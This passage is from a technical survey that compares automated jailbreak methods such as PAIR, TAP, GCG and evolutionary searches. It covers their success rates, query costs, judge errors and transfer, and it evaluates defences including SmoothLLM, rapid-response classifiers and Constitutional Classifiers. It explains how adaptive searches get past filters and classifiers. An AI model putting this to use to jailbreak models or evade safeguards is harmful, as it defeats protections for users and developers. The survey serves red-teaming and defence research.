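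Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in representations that models share. But imitation makes two models more alike in both behaviour and representations, so the same result supports Gupta and colleagues' view that shared behaviour is enough for transfer. Gupta and colleagues' proof includes a case where text transfers perfectly between models with different representations, though these differ only by a change of coordinates. Shared representations therefore predict transfer well, but it is less certain that they cause it.

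The finding about strength is better supported, and it helps explain the asymmetry in the older tables. A search that stops at its first success on an easy model will collect many prompts that succeeded once by luck. Testing each prompt several times on the source model and keeping only the reliable ones should raise the transfer rate, whichever account of the mechanism is right. Overfitting is best seen as another reason heavily optimised prompts, such as GCG's, fail to transfer.

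### Newer models

These measurements all use old models. The most recent closed model in the tables is o1-preview, from 2024, and its results depend on refusal phrases. Khandelwal sent 15 prompts that had caused failures in Llama 3.1 8B to the larger Llama 3.3 70B and reports that a substantial fraction also failed there, but gives no rate. Prompts with conflicting instructions transferred best. This is weak evidence of a shared flaw, because some of those prompts contain instructions that no model could follow together, and most of the failures involved reasoning or following instructions, not harmful content.

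The tighter relationship among larger models could mean that transfer becomes easier to predict as models grow, especially if their representations are converging, as some researchers think. A prompt bred on an open model may still fail against a current commercial system because separate classifiers block it, even if the model would have answered.

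## How do the methods compare in success and cost?

The fullest early comparison of PAIR and TAP comes from TAP's own developers, Mehrotra and colleagues, who ran both methods on the same 50 requests with the same attacker (Vicuna-13B) and judge (GPT-4). Newer models have since replaced all the targets, so the results help to compare the two methods but not to judge any model in use now. The "per jailbreak" columns divide the mean number of queries per request by the success rate.

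| Target | TAP: ASR | TAP: queries per request | TAP: per jailbreak | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: queries per request | PAIR: per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 12 | 94% | 14.7 | 16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 1,660 | 0% | 60.0 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 23.1 | 30 | 56% | 37.7 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 32 | 60% | 39.6 | 66 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 27 | 44% | 47.1 | 107 |
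| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 17 | 78% | 40.3 | 52 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 17 | 86% | 27.6 | 32 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 13 | 81% | 11.3 | 14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 194 | 24% | 55.0 | 229 |

TAP succeeded more often on every target, although its lead on Llama-2 was only two requests. Its 30-point lead on GPT-4 was nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The results on Claude 3 Opus are harder to interpret because TAP used twice as many queries as PAIR. PAIR's searches seem to have stopped at 60 queries, while TAP could use up to 340. Four consecutive PAIR searches would use at most 240 queries and, if they were independent, could succeed on up to 67% of requests (1 − 0.76⁴). TAP's higher query limit could therefore explain its whole lead on Claude 3 Opus, but not its lead on GPT-4-Turbo, where it averaged fewer than half as many queries as PAIR.

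PAIR's results for Gemini Pro are not quite consistent. No whole number of successes out of 50 gives 81%, and if each failed search had used 60 queries, the failures alone would account for the entire mean of 11.3 queries. Some of the failed searches probably ended early because of errors.

The size of TAP's lead also depends on the judge. In this study, GPT-4 wrongly counted 13% of failed responses as jailbreaks and missed no real ones. When the team labelled the responses by hand, TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4-Turbo was 18 points instead of 40.

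### Counting the failures

Chao and colleagues had reported PAIR's efficiency as queries per success, which averages over successful searches only. A failed search uses up to 90 queries, and none of them count towards this average. If s is the success rate, q the mean number of queries in a successful search and Q the number in a failed one, then each jailbreak really costs

> [s × q + (1 − s) × Q] / s

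queries. For GPT-4 this is (0.48 × 23.7 + 0.52 × 90) / 0.48, or about 121. The table applies the same sum to all of PAIR's original targets, again now superseded.

| Target | ASR | Queries per success | Queries per jailbreak, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2,200 |
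| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,900 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | none in about 9,000 |

Claude 1 looks almost as easy to jailbreak as Vicuna if we count only the queries used in successful attempts. If we also count the queries used in failed attempts, each successful jailbreak of Claude 1 takes about 130 times as many queries as one of Vicuna. Stopping searches early also lowers the number of queries per success, because a search with a small budget can succeed only within those few queries.

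The largest figures are rough. PAIR succeeded on only four requests against Llama-2, so the true number of queries per success could plausibly be anywhere from 900 to 8,000. The 2,200-query figure also doesn't predict how many queries a particular request will need, because a few requests may take 50 each while others never succeed however long the search runs.

### Calls, tokens and money

PAIR sends the target 121 queries per jailbreak, but makes about 364 model calls in total because it also calls the attacker and judge.

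TAP's query count leaves out the prompts that its attacker writes and its topic check deletes. If 60% of its prompts were off topic, the 28.8 queries TAP averaged on GPT-4 would require 72 attacker calls, 72 topic checks and 29 judge scores, or about 202 calls including the queries themselves. PAIR's 39.6 queries require about 119 calls. Dividing by each method's success rate gives about 224 calls per jailbreak for TAP and 198 for PAIR. TAP can therefore need more calls in total even though it sends fewer queries to the target, but queries may still matter most to an attacker who wants to avoid attention from the target's developer.

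Chao and colleagues report that PAIR costs about $0.03 and takes 34 seconds on Vicuna, while GCG takes 1.8 hours on a specialised processor. These figures seem to cover only successful searches, and counting failures would roughly double the price. Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP costs less than $3 per request on commercial models. Most of the price difference between PAIR and TAP probably comes from the models involved, since TAP used GPT-4 as its judge and PAIR used the free classifier Llama Guard. The TAP figure is also an upper limit, while PAIR's is an average.

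Newer targets cost more to attack because many of them reason before they answer. The original experiments with PAIR and TAP capped responses at 150 tokens. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) raises the limit to 1,024, because reasoning can use up much of a lower limit in models such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Gemini 3 Pro. With PAIR's default 30 streams of three rounds, a search used about 348,000 tokens across the attacker, target and judge, or nearly 3,900 per round in each stream. The paper calls this too expensive for large tests of commercial models and mostly uses three streams of five rounds.

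### How a search exploits its judge

Before choosing Llama Guard, Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 responses, about half of them jailbreaks. Three experts labelled each response, and the majority label was treated as correct. A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge counts as a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
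|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Small BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but the PAIR team chose Llama Guard because it had a low rate of false positives and other researchers could run the same model. Llama Guard missed almost half of the real jailbreaks, so PAIR's published success rates may be too low. This affects the comparison with TAP, because GPT-4 judged TAP's attacks and its errors would make those rates too high.

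False positives do more damage in a search than in a single test. If the judge wrongly accepts a failed response with probability f, the chance of at least one false success in n attempts is

> 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, a search of 90 queries has a 60% chance of producing a false success. At 7%, the chance is 99.9%. Yet PAIR found no jailbreaks on Claude 2 in about 9,000 queries with Llama Guard as the judge, so the error rate on those responses must have been well below 0.1%. Plain refusals are easy to recognise, so most false positives probably come from responses that start to comply, answer vaguely or answer a different question. An attacker trying to avoid refusals gets more of these responses.

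In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026), PAIR reported 8 successes in 50 requests on one target and 12 on another without the paper's own defence, but a further check confirmed only 5 on each. GPTFuzzer's confirmed rate was 20%, twice PAIR's, but with 50 requests the difference is only 5 successes.

Methods that make thousands of attempts are the most exposed to judge errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that really are jailbreaks. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction tends to understate success if the judge accepted several responses to the same request, since only one of them has to be a real jailbreak.

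Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) starts from 596 responses with human labels. Adding harmless framing around the unchanged harmful text reversed the verdicts of general language models 57% to 100% of the time. A classifier trained for the task changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time. A target that opens with a refusal and then complies could therefore be judged safe. The paper recommends that researchers check their judge against human labels and publish its precision and its recall (the share of real jailbreaks it catches).

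Those two figures show how far a judge distorts a success rate, because

> reported successes / real successes = recall / precision

*JailMeter* (2026) compares eight methods of judging whether a jailbreak succeeded, using the same set of responses. The method from JailbreakRadar had 98.6% recall but only 29.1% precision, so it would report about 3.4 times as many successes as there were. The method from StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to avoid inflated scores, detected only 26% of the real jailbreaks. Such large differences between judges can easily outweigh a real difference between attacks. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reached the same conclusion in tests on small models.

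### Why papers disagree

Even a single paper can give two answers, like the 88% and 93% that Chao and colleagues report for PAIR's default version on Vicuna.

Success rates are hard to compare between papers partly because the papers use the same name for different models. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests against "GPT-4", while Mehrotra and colleagues report 60% in the TAP paper. But Chao and colleagues attacked a January 2024 preview version, which their paper calls GPT-4-Turbo when it serves as a judge. Their result is therefore better compared with PAIR's 44% against GPT-4-Turbo in the TAP paper. The two studies also used different requests, attackers and judges, so the closeness of 48% and 44% could be a coincidence.

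GCG's success rates on Llama-2-7B differ much more. Mehrotra and colleagues give 54%, which they took from the PAIR paper. The July 2024 version of that paper gives 2% on JailbreakBench, with the same budget of about 256,000 evaluations but different requests and a different judge.

Papers also use different thresholds for success when they report attack success rates. PAIR and TAP originally counted an attack as successful only if it scored 10 on their 10-point scale. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a defence, counts scores of 9 or more because none of its PAIR runs reached 10. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts scores of 6 or more.

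Methods compared in the same table can have different budgets. Tan and colleagues gave their own method ten queries per request, PAIR 90 and TAP up to 340. Another rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, had 40 rounds and a library of 55 strategies that it had built beforehand from 150 other requests. These budgets favour the older methods, which makes the new method's lead more impressive. But PAIR and TAP used GPT-4o-mini to determine when to stop, while AutoDAN-Turbo used a different judge, so judge errors may have affected the searches differently.

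An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. Maple and colleagues got success rates from 17% to 69% with PAIR on Mistral-7B by changing only its strategy and number of rounds. Their Variant Sensitivity Measure summarises this spread. A new method can look much better than PAIR simply because its developers tuned their own method and not PAIR.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike quantities. PAIR's results support that view. Differences of 10 or 20 points between papers are weak evidence about the methods. Even within one paper, a comparison is convincing only if the requests, budgets and judge are the same.

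### Comparisons under shared conditions

Benchmarks released in 2024 removed some of these differences. HarmBench and JailbreakBench supply shared requests and judges, and StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing a response is as well as whether the model refused. Researchers still use these benchmarks' requests and judges, but the early rankings are outdated because they cover models that developers have replaced. Attacks tested on the same benchmark can still differ in settings and budget.

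Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair comparison in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which uses persuasion techniques, on 50 HarmBench requests. Each method could make up to 25 attempts per request. Afterwards, a HarmBench classifier that played no part in the search judged every response, so a mistake by the search's own judge couldn't end a run early or inflate its result.

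PAIR and TAP did better overall than Crescendo and PAP with the same number of queries, and TAP did best when the target was much more capable than the attacker. But Crescendo and PAP did better on the most resistant targets. Crescendo had stronger results in its original paper, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Havaei, Wu and Liu in which TAP beat both Crescendo and AutoDAN-Turbo.

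This comparison is better evidence for TAP than its developers' own experiments, because the researchers were comparing existing methods instead of promoting a new one. However, it covers no genetic algorithms or fuzzers. Results for the evolutionary method REPRO don't fill that gap, because Alotaibi and Ahmed copied the results for rival methods from the original papers and used the same judge to guide REPRO's search and decide its final success rate. They acknowledge both points and describe the results as a catalogue of one method's performance, not a ranking.

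### Results on recent models

PAIR now does badly against the strongest commercial models. Its default version had a 0% success rate in the test that used 348,000 tokens per search. The *For Research Purpose Only* experiments also reproduced PAIR's high success rate on Vicuna, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the poor results.

Open models are more vulnerable. Feffer and colleagues used PAIR to refine thousands of attack prompts against five of them, from an early Mistral-7B to GLM-5.2, a large reasoning model that they compressed to fit their hardware. Of 20,812 valid results, 16% to 18% were successful, depending on how precisely the attacker's instructions named the harm. These rates count each attack prompt separately, and many prompts sought the same kind of harm, so the rates aren't comparable with the share of requests that PAIR can eventually jailbreak. They are also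 generous because the threshold for success was only 6 out of 10.

In the same experiment, the success rate varied with the instructions people wrote for the attacker. Prompts succeeded 21.7% of the time when those instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The instructions came from only five templates, so other differences between the templates could explain both gaps. Even so, when researchers test two models with different attacker instructions, a difference in success rates may come from the instructions rather than the models.

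The best recent figures for TAP come from prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that TAP's success rate was below 5% on GPT-5 but reached about 67% in one group of tasks on the small open model Qwen3-4B. On GPT-5, prompts that TAP had optimised across many tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time, and prompts optimised for one task succeeded 4.5% of the time. But the general prompts worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs, about twice as many as the specific ones. For an attacker who can keep trying, the share of task pairs on which an attack works at least once matters more than its average success rate.

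Evolutionary methods have far higher reported success rates. *OpenRT* (2026) presents a framework that runs many attacks through the same interface and lets researchers swap the target, the requests or the judge. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, *OpenRT* tested 37 attacks on 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. EvoSynth, which evolves programs that write prompts, had the best result of any method, succeeding on every request for 18 of the 20 models. REPRO's result was similar, at 100% on 36 models.

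A model's resistance to PAIR is weak evidence that it resists newer methods, so PAIR's 0% doesn't show that current models resist automated search in general. The 100% rates may not be due to evolution, since EvoSynth and REPRO are also newer than PAIR, have more elaborate attackers and can run for longer. No test has given all three methods the same attacker model, number of calls and independent judge.

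### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

The choice of attacker may matter as much as the choice of method. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attacker models and 29 targets. Chat models often refuse to help with red teaming, so the team first trained the attackers not to refuse. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its test score. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. To describe both effects together, the team converted scores and success rates to log-odds, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). They defined the capability gap between attacker a and target t as

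> δ = logit(a's score) − logit(t's score)

and fitted a line for each target. The median line, without the Llama models that fitted poorly, was

> logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

For example, the strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. The line predicts that this attacker would succeed on 68% of requests against a target scoring 40%, 31% against an equally capable target and 9% against one scoring 80%. Feffer and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026 when they added a frontier model to their experiment. It raised success rates when it attacked the open models, and it was harder to jailbreak than they were.

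Capability itself may not protect the target, because more capable models also tend to be newer and their developers may have trained them more carefully to refuse. Four early Llama models support this explanation, since they were far more resistant than their scores would predict. Llama-2 was known for refusing even harmless requests, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama-3-8B had been trained on attacks. Forecasts that future models will be harder to jailbreak therefore depend on developers continuing to invest in safety training.

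The attackers' results are easier to interpret because the team removed refusals from all of them in much the same way. Success correlated most strongly with scores on social-science questions, which may reflect skill at persuasion. But all the test scores rise together, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of any one ability.

A better judge helped much less than a better attacker. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two attackers and changed only the judge inside the loop. The share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed, so the judge's scores did little to help the attacker write better prompts. A stronger judge was better at picking out the best of the 25. TAP's success rate did collapse when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but there a false success ended the search, whereas Panfilov and colleagues kept every response and judged them all afterwards. A cheap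 judge may therefore be good enough during a search if it can't end the search by mistake.

### Were the answers any use?

A jailbroken model may comply and still give a wrong answer, which many judges won't notice. Even people need expert knowledge to tell whether a dangerous set of instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them and checked whether the answers were correct. They define the jailbreak tax as

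> (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

where accuracy before is that of the original model, and accuracy after covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

PAIR had one of the highest taxes. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school-level word problems, but after a PAIR jailbreak it solved only about 8%, a tax of about 91%. On harder competition problems, PAIR's tax was over 80% and TAP's was over 40%. Other jailbreaks, including one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy little or not at all, so getting past a refusal doesn't necessarily make a model less capable.

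An attack that succeeds on 90% of requests with a tax of 80% yields fewer correct answers than one that succeeds on 30% with no tax. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax, so readers can't use a table of success rates to rank attacks by how many correct answers they yield.

Part of PAIR's tax probably comes from drift, where the attacker changes the problem while rewriting it. Changing one number in a mathematics problem is enough to make the answer wrong. The team also tested a version of PAIR in which the attacker was instructed not to change the question, and gave TAP's attacker a similar instruction. But an attacker can ignore instructions, and TAP's tax was still large. Checking whether each rewritten problem had the same solution as the original would separate drift from a real decline in the target's reasoning.

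In a more realistic test, the team reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's ordinary safety training would make it refuse them. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, and the highest tax of any attack was 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about the same for larger and smaller Llama models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that, among newer models, the tax shrank as the models became more capable. Its tests covered 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using biology questions. Opus 4.6 lost very little accuracy under nearly all the attacks when it had the most time to reason. The two studies used different attacks and subjects, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the newer one is a better guide to current models.

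Even there, performance dropped on tasks that need a lot of reasoning and on an initial set of tasks in which the model acted as an agent. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against the classifiers that now protect Claude models. But when an attack does get through, it is becoming less safe to rely on the answer being wrong or useless.

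## Which defences stop a whole family of prompts?

Blocking one jailbreak prompt does little to stop its variants. A filter that looks for the exact text fails as soon as an attacker changes a word, and an updated model may refuse the original prompt but still answer prompts derived from it. To stop a whole family, a defence has to target something that all its members share and that rewriting can't easily remove. This could be fragile wording, a persuasion technique, the harmful answer or the series of failed attempts that a search produces.

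### Random edits and improbable text

SmoothLLM targets jailbreak prompts that depend on their exact wording. It makes several copies of each incoming prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy and sends all the copies to the model. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal. Each copy is in effect a mutated child of the original prompt, so SmoothLLM tests how well the prompt's effect survives small mutations.

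The vote magnifies differences in survival. Suppose that there are ten copies, that the prompt gets through only if it works on more than half of them, and that each copy works with probability s, independently of the others. The chance of getting through is

> Σ C(10, k) s^k (1 − s)^(10 − k), for k from 6 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of ten. If a prompt survives 70% of random edits, it gets through 85% of the time. If it survives 30% of them, it gets through only 5% of the time. Successful Best-of-N prompts usually fail when someone resends them unchanged, so a vote should stop most of them.

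Chao and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with ten copies and a 10% rate of random changes. They also tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds too improbable. For a text of n tokens,

> perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The perplexity limit is the highest perplexity of any JailbreakBench request, so all 100 requests would pass in their original wording. The table shows success rates with and without the defences. The GCG suffixes used on the two GPT models came from Vicuna.

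| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| GCG | None | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Changing a few characters can break a GCG suffix but usually leaves the meaning of a PAIR prompt clear. PAIR's prompts also read like ordinary English, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. Even so, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna by more than half.

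The perplexity filter removed two-thirds of PAIR's successes on GPT-3.5 but only 8% on Vicuna, which is odd because the filter examines only the prompt. Either the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 were less natural, or some of them failed when the team sent them again.

SmoothLLM needs ten answers for every request when it uses ten copies. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also tested a version with two copies, which needs only one extra query. SmoothLLM also scrambles harmless requests, which may make their answers worse. A perplexity filter takes much less computation, but it could block legitimate text that is unusual.

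### When the search can adapt

Chao and colleagues found their prompts on undefended models and then tested them on defended ones, which is a static evaluation. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker searches against the defended model and can respond to its refusals.

Static tests understate what a search can do. PAIR stops at its first success, so none of these prompts had needed to survive scrambling. If SmoothLLM were in place during the search, PAIR would treat a blocked prompt as another failure and continue. On Vicuna, 39 of PAIR's 88 successful prompts (44%) survived SmoothLLM. If an attacker had three different working prompts for each of those 88 requests, each with an independent 44% chance of surviving, at least one would survive for about 73 requests. The true figure would be lower if prompts for some requests are always fragile, but feedback from the defended model could raise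 it.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on models screened by Llama Guard, which replaced any answer it classified as harmful with a refusal. TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests with GPT-4 and 96% with GPT-4o, in fewer than 50 queries on average. Without Llama Guard, the rates were 90% and 94%, so the guard made no clear difference. Llama Guard misses many jailbreaks, and TAP has to find only one of them for each request. Newer models and classifiers have since replaced the ones tested.

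*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest adaptive test, covering 12 published defences. Most of these had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers' methods included reinforcement learning and a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the mutations. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

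Only two of the 12 were mainly defences against jailbreaks. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adds text optimised to make the model refuse, and attackers reached a 98% success rate against it. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its internal representations of harmful content, and attackers reached 100%. The other ten defences were designed to stop prompt injection. Two of these change how the prompt presents trusted instructions or untrusted data. The success rate against them was as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks, but above 95% with an adaptive search.

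Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large amount of computation, and their search against filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a company doesn't have to reveal. Their results therefore show that these defences can fail, but give little idea of the resources an ordinary attacker would need. People also did better than automated search. On a selected set of tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

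### Learning a family from one example

Some developers may accept that a new jailbreak will occasionally work and focus on quickly blocking similar prompts. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways to do this, and the most effective had three steps.

1. The developer captures one successful example of a jailbreak strategy.
2. A language model writes 1,000 variants that use the same strategy for a range of harmful requests.
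3. The developer trains an input classifier on the captured prompt, the variants and a similar number of harmless prompts.

The second step works like a fuzzer run by the defender, with the captured prompt as its seed. It produces close variants of a known attack, whereas automated red teaming usually looks for new kinds of attack.

Peng and colleagues tested six strategies, including PAIR and Crescendo, on GPT-4o and two small open models. After the classifier learned from one example of each strategy, attack success rates fell by an average of 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies. On unseen variants of those strategies, they fell by 93.6%. The defence therefore generalised well beyond the captured prompts, though less well when the strategy changed.

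Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the team trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the captured examples, the average attack success rate was 12% across both sets of tests. With 1,000 variants per strategy, it was about 1.3%. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest lowered the success rate by about 40%, though the improvement wasn't steady.

In another defence, a language model wrote text-matching rules for the captured prompts and their variants. With one example of each strategy to work from, these rules cut attack success on familiar strategies by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse on the altered versions. A rule can match wording that a family shares but miss a descendant that expresses the same technique differently.

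The trained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but Peng and colleagues had adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady. They also acknowledge that its training data included harmless conversations from the same collection as the test, which probably helped.

These tests were static, meaning the team chose the altered strategies in advance and ran no search against the updated classifier. The method also depends on the developer noticing the first successful jailbreak soon enough. This may be acceptable when an attacker needs many answers to cause harm, but the method is much less useful when one answer is enough.

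### Training the model on generated attacks

Developers can also train the target itself to refuse the prompts that a search finds. Rainbow Teaming trained Llama 2 on the prompts it had found. The model then resisted almost all the prompts from other runs, but a new search still succeeded 39% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues found even larger gaps between static and adaptive tests. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed 2% of the time on a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the time against a search. Another trained defence, StruQ, failed in every case they tried. They argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise, and that the search needs to run during training. In mathematical terms, the aim is to choose the model's parameters θ to solve

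> min over θ of the average, over requests, of [max over P of L(θ, P)]

where P is any attack prompt for a given request, and L is a loss that is high when the model complies. Training on a fixed list replaces the inner maximum with the worst prompt on the list. Once the model refuses those prompts, the list gives it nothing new to learn, even if an attacker could still find other prompts that work.

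Repeatedly searching for the worst input and training on it has made image classifiers robust to the kinds of attack used. This is harder for language models because no known search reliably finds the worst prompt. GPT-Red is one attempt to supply new attacks during training.

A defence can also target a jailbreak technique's effect inside the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations on a harmful request alone with its activations on the same request inside a jailbreak template. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into many distinct features, to find which features the template changed. Their method, CC-Delta, shifts those features back towards their values for the plain request while the model is running.

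The team selected the features using only five templates, but the defence also helped against attacks that completely reworded the request, and it made PAIR less effective in an adaptive test with up to 20 rounds. Some of these very different prompts must therefore have affected the model in similar ways, which is encouraging for anyone trying to block a whole family. But PAIR used its ordinary procedure, so the test was easier than one with a search designed to beat this particular defence.

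Stronger correction made the four small open models safer but worse at following instructions. CC-Delta offered a better trade-off than a similar method that shifted activations without separating them into features. Assogba and colleagues also tested a commercial moderation filter, which did not fully stop PAIR.

In the same comparison, Circuit Breakers reduced fluency almost to zero on three of the four models. The team measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, where Circuit Breakers is designed to disrupt the model, so the result doesn't show that harmless requests would get garbled answers.

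### Classifiers trained on broad synthetic data

A successful jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, however the attacker rewrites the prompt. A classifier run on the model's answers can therefore stop many families of prompts, including ones its developers have never seen.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. A language model without safety training uses the list to write many harmful and harmless examples. The training set also includes translations and paraphrases of these examples, versions altered with known jailbreak techniques, new attacks from automated red teaming, and a large pool of harmless text.

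The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer before the model finishes writing it.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They were asked to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but nobody submitted a method that got even half the detail of an unprotected model on all ten. However, the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

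An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. The team left some jailbreak techniques out of training to test whether the classifiers would generalise. The test prompts were fixed, so the 95% doesn't predict how well the classifiers would withstand a search that adapts to their responses.

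The team also reran a sample of the human testers' prompts to see what each layer contributed.

| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first row looks surprisingly low, since a model without safety training should answer almost anything. Sharma and colleagues think the testers had often changed the meaning of a question to avoid the classifiers, which would mean that human attackers drift from the original question too. A defence that forces attackers to ask for something less harmful has partly worked, even when it doesn't block the prompt.

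Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system cheaper and judged each answer together with the prompt that produced it. In the final version, a probe reads the protected model's activations and checks every conversation at almost no cost. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

> final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

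The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

The table compares four versions. The testers tried to get answers to eight harmful questions, and a high-risk jailbreak is one that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Costs are relative to the earlier classifiers.

| Version | Cost | Production requests refused | High-risk jailbreaks | Test queries |
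|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final version clearly needs less computation, and it refuses about one request in 2,000 (0.05%). The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and payments between some rounds of testing.

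Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme found no such jailbreak for the version with two separate classifiers either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A prize competition can therefore miss weaknesses that a more determined attacker would find.

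A defence can still be useful if it only makes jailbreaks slower to find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every frontier system it tested, but that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Resistance was only weakly correlated with a model's general capability (R² = 0.097), which suggests that these gains came mainly from work on safeguards.

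### Detecting the search

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated search found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and defeated GPT-5's input classifier, but triggered many flags in the process. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, as well as checking each one separately.

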